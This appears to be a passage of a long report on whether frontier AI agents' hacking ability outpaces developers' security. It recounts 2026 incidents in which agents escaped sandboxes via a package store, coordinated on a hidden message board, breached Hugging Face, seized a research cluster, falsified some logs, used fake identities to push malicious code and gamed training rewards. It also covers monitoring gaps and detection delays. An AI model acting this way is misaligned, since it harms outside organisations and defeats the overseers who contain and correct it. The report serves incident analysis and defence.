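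The cost of an attack is also no longer a good guide to the attacker's skill. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so RAND's amateur with $1,000 could pay for five runs, and a criminal gang with $1 million could pay for almost 6,000. An outside amateur would have trouble getting the model without its misuse filters, but a developer's own testers use such unfiltered models as part of their work. The low cost doesn't mean that a network needs SL5 protection against every agent.

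The scale also covers only the weights, but an agent's work may give it legitimate access to test clusters, package stores and credentials. A developer that truly meets SL4 for its weights could therefore already be past the crossover for its research infrastructure.

The rating is still useful, though it isn't enough on its own. Binary allowlisting restricts what an agent can run on a machine, just as it does for an intruder. Isolated networks and fewer accounts also limit how far an agent can get. A company that moved from SL3 to SL4 would probably become safer from its own models, but the rating doesn't measure by how much.

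*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes judging risk model by model. Developers would list every model they use internally, including variants with the safeguards removed and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. For each model, the developer would assess what it can do, what internal systems it can reach, and what would happen if it became an insider threat. Models that pose more risk than the company's leading public model would get stronger protection by default. This would at least connect a model's ability to its access, which a single company-wide security level can't do. It would also cover small research variants that might otherwise never get a full evaluation because nobody plans to release them.

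Anthropic already publishes a separate assessment of the danger from its own models. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to act without being noticed) and that known misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends) is likely to cause little harm. It is less confident about the case where a model is badly misaligned throughout and nobody has realised, saying only that its measures are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm. Those measures include weight security, sandboxes for training and tests, human or automated review of code changes, and monitoring of internal use. One limitation the company lists is that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

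According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic used the same report to raise its rating for the risk of smaller harms, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents involving its models. The company sets these ratings itself, based on both what a model could do and what it would be inclined to do. A "low" rating could therefore be accurate even if security is weak, provided Anthropic is right that its models rarely try to cause harm.

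### Turning models on a working platform

A more direct check is to give a model access to a real system and see how far it gets. AISI did this with its own research platform. Its paper *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the platform, a separate version that engineers use for testing. The copy had no real data or users, but it had the same defences, detection systems and flaws as the live platform.

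AISI assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine, a starting point similar to that of an agent at an AI company. The attacker aimed to get more permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

The teams tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws. In the second, a model worked on its own in the staging copy and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action before it ran.

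Having the model read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit. Some reports described deliberate design choices, and others described problems that another part of the system already prevented. Experienced engineers had to sort through them all, so this method took the most human time, even though it was the easiest to set up. Counting the flaws a model reports can therefore mislead a developer about how secure it is.

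The other two methods both found a serious misconfiguration in how the platform separated its users. It let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. An attacker had to combine five steps to exploit it, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would have been unlikely to find it. One model found the attack using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

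A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced monitoring system correctly flagged some of its aggressive behaviour as unusual. Whether a company detects such an attack could therefore depend on which product it has bought. An alert also only helps if someone acts on it before the agent finishes.

The exercise is stronger evidence about real defences than any of AISI's results on simulated networks, because nobody had planted the flaws and AISI itself had been relying on the same configuration. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, because AISI is a government institute and a large company's research systems may be better protected, or may have many more places to make the same kind of mistake. The study gives no success rate over repeated runs, so it shows that models could get through but not how reliably. AISI thinks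 the models could have found more with larger token budgets.

Two other AISI projects tested sandboxes. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests in which strong models could break out of sandboxes with known kinds of weakness. The following month, it reported on OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had run in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It learned all this without escaping the sandbox, and such information would be useful to an attacker who wanted to go further.

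### METR's assessment of four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied AI companies' models, including their capabilities, their alignment and how they were monitored. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to specific nonpublic information, such as how the companies used those models internally. That is much better access than outsiders have when they use public information to place a company on RAND's scale.

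METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment. Starting one takes a gap in the company's controls as well as skill, so the conclusion is partly about weak security. If monitoring had been good enough to catch any attempt at the outset, a rogue deployment would not have been plausible, however skilled the agents were at hacking.

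The word "minimal" limits the finding considerably. Starting a few unnoticed agents is much easier than keeping them running once a company tries to shut them down, and copying the weights to an outside computer is harder still. "Plausibly" is also a judgement rather than a measured rate. The same conclusion could describe a company where one attempt in three would succeed and one where one in a thousand would, although the two would need very different responses.

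AISI's Control Red Team has been attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, which watch what agents do and flag suspicious actions, to find their weaknesses. It published early lessons in July. This work comes closer to testing real defences than a review of documents does, and it covers monitoring, which AISI's own simulated networks had left out.

### Two measurements without a common unit

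Testers measure a model's hacking ability by running it many times on test networks and counting successes, which gives results such as twelve successes in twelve runs. People judge a company's security mostly by comparing its controls with a list of requirements and asking what kind of attacker those controls would stop, which gives results such as "at or just below SL3". These results are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly to see whether the model's hacking ability exceeds the company's security.

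Time would be a better common measure, because it covers both how long a model takes to reach its target and how long a security team takes to notice and stop it. Suppose a team takes 24 hours on average to detect an attack, is equally likely to detect it at any moment, and stops it at once. The chance that an attack lasting *t* hours finishes before the team detects it is then e^(−*t*/24). GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, which would give it a 17% chance of finishing in time. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, which would give it a 53% chance. The company's defences would be the same in both cases and would get the same audit rating, but the faster model would be about three times as likely to succeed.

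The 24-hour figure is invented, and real detection is less regular. A noisy attack might set off an alarm in the first minute, while a quiet one could go unnoticed for weeks. A developer could measure its own figure by running its strongest model against a realistic copy of its systems while the security team worked as normal, and recording how far the model got, how long it took and when somebody stopped it. AISI's cloud exercise came fairly close to this, and OpenAI later began using its models to test its own systems.

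Published results of this kind about AI developers are rare, and the best-known one came from outsiders. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which people look for flaws so that a company can fix them. Claude helped to defeat a leading developer's actual defences rather than a simulation of them. But skilled people were directing it, so we can't tell from this result how much Claude contributed and how much they did.

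No one can calculate a success rate from a case like this either, because a break-in at OpenAI makes the news, while the many bug hunters who find nothing have no reason to publish. OpenAI's defences were weak if Hacktron was the first team to try seriously with a recent model, but fairly strong if it was the thousandth.

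## The July 2026 compromise of OpenAI's research systems

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents in training runs and hacking tests repeatedly got past the barriers around them. They reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. Though unplanned, this was the fullest public test so far of a developer's real defences against its own models. The most complete account is the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. It differs in places from the company's July statements and is more reliable, because investigators had five more weeks to work out what had happened.

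### The test environment

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests with the misuse filters off, in containers that had no direct connection to the internet. The containers got their software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory had internet access because it had to download the packages from public sites. The containers' isolation from the internet therefore depended on Artifactory's security.

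Some research workloads also had limited web access through a second service, WebCache, which centrally controlled what an agent could reach. OpenAI says these arrangements balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The internal model, which only a few OpenAI staff used, carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained that model to be very persistent and to collaborate with other agents, but intended the agents in these tests to work alone. Some of the agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can get.

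### Notes in the package store

As far as OpenAI knows, an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. The service was there to supply software, and nobody had intended agents to store files in it. On May 8, an agent in a training run got a task that depended on online documents it couldn't reach. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and they came to use Artifactory as a message board.

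The agents could do this without exploiting a flaw because their shared Artifactory login allowed them to write files. An alarm designed to detect break-ins probably wouldn't have gone off.

By May 26, agents had used information from the message board to help find a flaw in Artifactory that gave them internet access. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache to reach Hugging Face, where they created a repository with strangers' credentials that they had found exposed online. This happened more than six weeks before other agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, but OpenAI has no evidence that it contributed to that intrusion.

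Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered.

Models that OpenAI trained after the message board began could also use it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk that OpenAI gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference. By that account, OpenAI began training the persistent research model on June 11, and the model could benefit from messages that earlier models had left. A weakness in a training environment may do more damage than the same weakness elsewhere, because a model can learn to use it before anyone repairs it.

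On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator access to Artifactory. Within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts, and by June 29 they could run commands on the service.

### An alert, an outage and a restart

The first alert came on June 27, when a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of a port sweep (a search for network services that accept connections) inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test. Searching for open services is normal in a hacking exercise, which may have made the alert look less serious than it was.

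The agents kept their access for another week. Late on July 4, they sent Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working. Responders who investigated the failure on July 5 found changes to the service's configuration and an administrator account that no employee had authorised. They learned how far the agents had got only after the outage, and agents that sent less traffic might have kept their access for longer.

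OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It also blocked the flaw the agents had used and stopped giving new workloads the shared login. A rebuilt version came online early on July 6, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

OpenAI had closed the holes it knew about, but agents found another and reached the internet again at 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC). This was 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, but the hacking tests had been running again for about a day at most. Later on July 8, agents set up a new message board.

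Repairing the flaw gained OpenAI about a day against these agents. A repair normally gains a security team much more time, because few attackers can quickly find a new flaw in the same product.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On July 9, agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as their base outside OpenAI. Modal says its platform remained secure. The agents also used a leaked login to store files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) counted four such outside accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests.

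On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's production servers through the system that processes datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server process to administrator-level control in several clusters. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of these processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

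Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose model had attacked it. It had detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that picks out security alerts that need attention. It then used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, while the attacking agents faced no such filters. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

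A later, more detailed timeline from Hugging Face records about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The count starts two days before the first break-in on the production servers, apparently because it includes the agents' preparations at their outside base. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with hacking tests.

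The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems lasted about 58 hours, from 4:38 on July 11, when agents first extracted secrets from one of its servers, to 14:14 on July 13, the time of the last action in the company's reconstruction. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

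### Control of an OpenAI research cluster

OpenAI says the attack on its own infrastructure was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise and did not contribute to it. The company's first statement, on July 21, gave a different impression. In that version, the models moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access, and then went on to Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI says the models got out through Artifactory, and it treats the takeover of the cluster as a separate event.

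The internal attack began on July 9, when agents planted altered software in Artifactory under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the software. On July 13, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory a second time.

The most serious steps came on July 19. In one test, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape their container and take control of the machine it ran on. In another, agents running on a third model regained administrator access to Artifactory with material that earlier agents had left there. This model was also internal, from the same family as Astra but with different later training. The agents then gained full control of the cluster that supported the test environment's virtual machines, which gave them access to cloud credentials.

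The agents read 956 entries in the cloud secrets store. Some were credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and losing them is particularly harmful because the security team relies on that tool to see what an attacker is doing. They also opened public connections that may have exposed a small part of the test infrastructure to the internet.

The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on July 19 about unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights. The agents read the secrets at 14:43 and took control of the underlying machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Much of the damage that day therefore happened after the alert. A developer that measures only how fast it detects an attack would miss the delay between detection and response, which gave the agents time to continue.

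In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the files at Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response, and it told OpenAI that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service had appeared in its investigation. The companies recognised the link only when they compared their evidence.

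OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face breach on July 21. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the company had described another escape a day earlier, in which a pre-release model got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranked the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind the company had identified from its models. By then OpenAI had shut down the internal research model and begun a wider programme of repairs and pauses.

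### How long discovery took

The table counts from the day each compromise began to the day OpenAI discovered it or received the alert that led to its discovery.

| Compromise | Began | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator access to Artifactory | June 26 | July 5 | 9 days |
| Renewed internet access | July 8 | July 19 | 11 days |
| Hugging Face's production servers | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |

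In the first delay, a tool raised an alert within a day and responders correctly connected it with the test, but it took them eight more days and an outage to learn that the agents had administrator access. Weak sensors therefore had little to do with that delay. The second was a more straightforward failure of detection, since OpenAI reports no alert between July 8 and July 19.

The earliest internet access is harder to put in the table. Forty days passed between May 26 and the July 5 investigation, but one team saw some of this access at about the time it began.

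These periods are long compared with the time recent models need to carry out an attack. At a median of 42.6 hours per run, GPT-6 Astra could have completed about six consecutive runs on Zero Energy in the time OpenAI took to notice the renewed internet access. Zero Energy is a different network from OpenAI's, and GPT-6 Astra was not one of the models that attacked OpenAI in July. But a developer that takes a week or more to notice an attack can't count on detection to stop a model that can finish one in two days.

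The dates also help date the crossover. The agents could defeat Artifactory's security by June 26 at the latest, when they had full control of the service. They took over the research cluster more than three weeks later, but most of them had been busy with other targets, so a determined attack might have succeeded sooner.

### What OpenAI says the attack did not affect

OpenAI says the activity did not affect its customers' data or the functionality or availability of its products. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it checked that its published software was clean.

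OpenAI's statement about what was unaffected doesn't mention model weights. The company locked down the internal research models' weights during its response, but this precaution isn't evidence that agents had reached them.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment from the company but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

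About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The agents' instructions limited them to the assigned flaw in each task, and they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

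Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others could use it within hours. More than 50 agents had found the board within a few hours of its first message. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. One agent coordinated others, sending around a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while that agent was active. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched on the tests ever joined the board.

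Wijk and colleagues also noticed that many of the agents' runs, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, ended at the same time, around the start of July 12. The researchers don't know why. Hugging Face therefore faced a much weaker attack on the second day than it might have. It ended the intrusion within 58 hours, but that is not strong evidence that it could have done so against the full group.

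The investigators worked with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which they estimate covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the period they studied. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It invited the investigators back twice and provided a much fuller set after they pointed out the gaps. The investigators initially mistook the coordinating agent's name for the name of a project phase, and they discovered the mistake only on the third visit.

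The main limitation of the investigation was the amount of text. Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and they tended to describe the attackers' conduct too charitably. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. The attacking agents had also falsified some records of their own actions, though every falsification the investigators found was a small test.

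OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say that they noted the removal of any information important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their drafting choices.

The investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, the events in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

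The evidence is strongest for the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face reconstructed it partly from its own platform logs, and the outside investigators independently analysed the agents' messages and records, which OpenAI supplied. Both accounts broadly agree with OpenAI's on the course of the attack. The takeover of the research cluster matters more for judging the risk a developer faces from its own models, but the only public account of it is OpenAI's. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, which is some reassurance, though CrowdStrike's own conclusions aren't public. Forlini (2026) observes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's and leaves out the exact prompt the agents received.

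### Which layers failed

The first failure was in keeping agents isolated. OpenAI had blocked direct routes to the internet, and the blocks partly worked. On July 9, its outbound network controls stopped an agent that had already taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is not enough when a container can reach shared services that have their own connections.

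Only some of the weaknesses took exceptional skill to find. The agents discovered several zero-days in Artifactory that OpenAI couldn't have patched in advance. But the kernel flaw they used on July 19 was public, and according to Willison's summary of the Black Hat talk, some internal accounts had more permissions than they needed. Faster updates and narrower permissions might have protected the research cluster from these agents for longer, but would have done much less to keep them off the internet.

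Shared credentials made each weakness more damaging. Agents in tests that OpenAI meant to keep apart used the same Artifactory login, so they could read and write in the same place. The agents that gained administrator access on June 26 also started from this login. OpenAI withdrew it from new workloads on July 5 and 6, but it wasn't essential to the agents, which had another message board by July 8.

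Detection failed partly because OpenAI had not applied its best tool, chain-of-thought monitoring, to these tests. These monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and the company already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI says that the monitors it had deployed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the test is generous because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert a day or so before the breach would also have come after the agents had regained internet access, so it might have prevented the breach without keeping the agents inside OpenAI's network.

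Finally, OpenAI failed to escalate warnings to people who could act on them. Employees saw the message board in late May and again on June 27, but the leaders of the July 5 response didn't know it existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's blog post of the same day goes slightly further and says they "should have".

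Stopping the test on June 27 would probably have cut the agents' first period of administrator access from nine days to about one. It might not have protected Hugging Face, because the July agents got out through a different flaw after OpenAI had rebuilt the service. To protect Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the hacking tests off until it understood how agents had been communicating and reaching the internet since May. When the tests resumed on July 7, the people leading the response still didn't know what their colleagues had seen.

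## What part skill, open access and model behaviour each play

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by defeating barriers OpenAI had built to stop them. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models they were testing had also acted against real organisations, but those models already had a way to reach the internet. The difference matters a lot to a developer trying to judge whether its model's hacking skill exceeds what its security can contain.

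An undirected attack requires a model that is ready to act outside the limits of its task, and the model must either break a barrier or find one left open. The chance of an incident in a single run is roughly the chance that the model tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. When the barrier is open, nearly every attempt succeeds, so the number of incidents mostly reflects the model's behaviour. When the barrier is closed and working, a success is direct evidence that the model has passed the crossover for that barrier.

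### Claude models on a connection left open

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. All three happened in test environments that Irregular had supplied. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

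Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. It had trouble reaching its simulated target, found a real company with the same name and broke into that instead, gaining access to several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

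Anthropic calls the techniques basic and gives weak passwords as an example. The two victims it had reached by July 30 hadn't detected anything. Opus 4.7 had solved only 7 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, so a model that scores very badly on a test of building exploits can still break into a real company. The incidents are evidence of how weak some ordinary targets are, but they can't be used to judge Anthropic's own defences, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems.

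Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't show how often Claude goes out of bounds when it has the chance, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had an open connection. The count was also too low, because Anthropic's search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, disclosed the omission. The company then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

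The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic hadn't yet started using Mythos Preview internally, so incidents of this kind could happen before the jump in hacking ability that spring. They also weren't limited to Claude. In an August 4 post, OpenAI (2026) described a similar misconfiguration at Irregular that led an OpenAI model to exploit a real website, again because the site shared a name with a fictional target.

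### Deliberate internet access at AISI

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

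In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier.

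The agents went beyond the scope of their task, but none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

Every run had internet access, so the AISI figures come closer than Anthropic's to measuring how readily a model goes out of bounds. Mythos 5 did so in 21% of its runs. However, the runs influenced one another. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. The 21% may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would have gone out of bounds on its own.

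| Case | Way to the internet | Skill involved | Attack on the tester's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models at Irregular | Left open by mistake | Basic techniques | None reported |
| AISI's July test | Opened on purpose | Mainly deception, which failed | None |
| OpenAI's July tests | Closed, then broken through | Several zero-days | Takeover of a research cluster |

Only the OpenAI case shows models past the crossover. The other two cases show that a model may use an opening when it has one, which is why the crossover is dangerous.

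Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors searched transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through the company's sandbox to reach outside resources. Models did exploit various misconfigurations, though without compromising anything outside. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic doesn't say how many models tried to break out and failed, so the result may reflect strong sandboxes or models that rarely tested them.

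### Impossible tasks

The models in these cases had often run out of legitimate options, or believed they had. Two of the Claude incidents began when the model couldn't reach its assigned target. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to wrongly conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI already had a warning from the case in which a model given an impossible challenge targeted the test infrastructure. Epoch AI cited that case on July 22, three days before AISI's own incident began.

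The best numbers come from OpenAI, which found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

That ratio probably overstates the effect of impossibility itself. Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents also tend to work longer on tasks they can't finish, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Time spent stuck could explain much of the difference.

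An agent may also go out of bounds when its task can be solved. AISI reports that this happened in some runs even though the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Checking that every task has a solution should reduce the problem, and it takes little work compared with rebuilding a network. But a test meant to find the limit of a model's ability has to include tasks beyond that limit, and an agent that has failed for ten hours may struggle to tell whether a task is impossible or just too hard for it.

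### How training can reward going out of bounds

OpenAI traced some of its agents' behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Some tasks had rewarded agents for breaking the rules. In one, OpenAI asked an agent to get a post on a test website to show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gained administrator control of its machine, used it to change the time and got the reward.

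OpenAI then reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the July activity. Agents probed infrastructure outside the task more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that weren't supposed to have it, rose sharply.

A rising rate in one training run doesn't prove that the rewards caused it. Anthropic came closer to showing cause by training a model on 80 real training environments that the company knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack the simulated developer's internal systems and outside companies. The model had misbehaved less before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models also misbehaved less. Flawed training tasks can therefore produce behaviour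 that threatens a developer, at least in simulation.

It is less clear that they produced the behaviour of Mythos 5. Anthropic looked for a root cause of that model's faulty reasoning about its surroundings and didn't find a single one. Examples appeared in training transcripts but didn't become more frequent as training went on.

A model's readiness to break a barrier and its skill at doing so are also harder to separate than multiplying two chances suggests. Developers want agents that keep working on a hard problem and try unusual approaches, because such agents are more useful and score better. OpenAI's models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer they worked, the more they turned to methods outside the rules. Training agents to be persistent and try unusual approaches could therefore make them both better at breaking a barrier and more likely to try.

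### Whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were real

Much of the argument over the Claude incidents is about what the model thought its situation was. In a hacking exercise, the model is supposed to attack targets. If it has good reason to think that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, its attack on a real company is closer to an accident than to misconduct.

Anthropic at first took this view of its own cases. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation and never went back to the question. Anthropic largely accepted that stated conclusion.

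The September assessment is much less favourable. Anthropic edited the evidence the model had seen and reran it from various points in the transcript. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the same evidence, without the rest of the run, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to interpret it as a sign of a real system. This suggests that the model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it in whatever way let it continue the task.

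AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

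The other Claude models behaved differently, though not always better. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on, assuming it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model had stopped by itself, and Anthropic cited this in July as a hopeful sign. But it continued the attack in most reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

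Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Against real targets, they might take such actions less than 30% of the time, or they might wrongly conclude that the targets are simulated, as Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

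### GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests

AISI also examined whether OpenAI's newer models would do what Mythos 5 had done. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the network, so no real systems were at risk. The researchers turned off OpenAI's filters.

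GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the agent was still at an earlier stage of the attack, so all three models might have gone further with more time.

The main doubt about these results is that the model may have noticed the environment was fake. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the behaviour, but they still find the behaviour concerning.

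Adding one sentence to the instructions sharply reduced unsanctioned actions. The researchers tested this on ten of their 100 scenarios, the ones that had most often drawn out-of-bounds behaviour from GPT-6 Astra in early testing. With the standard instructions, the model took unsanctioned actions in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. This supports the view that unclear instructions contributed to the real incidents, though clear instructions didn't eliminate the behaviour.

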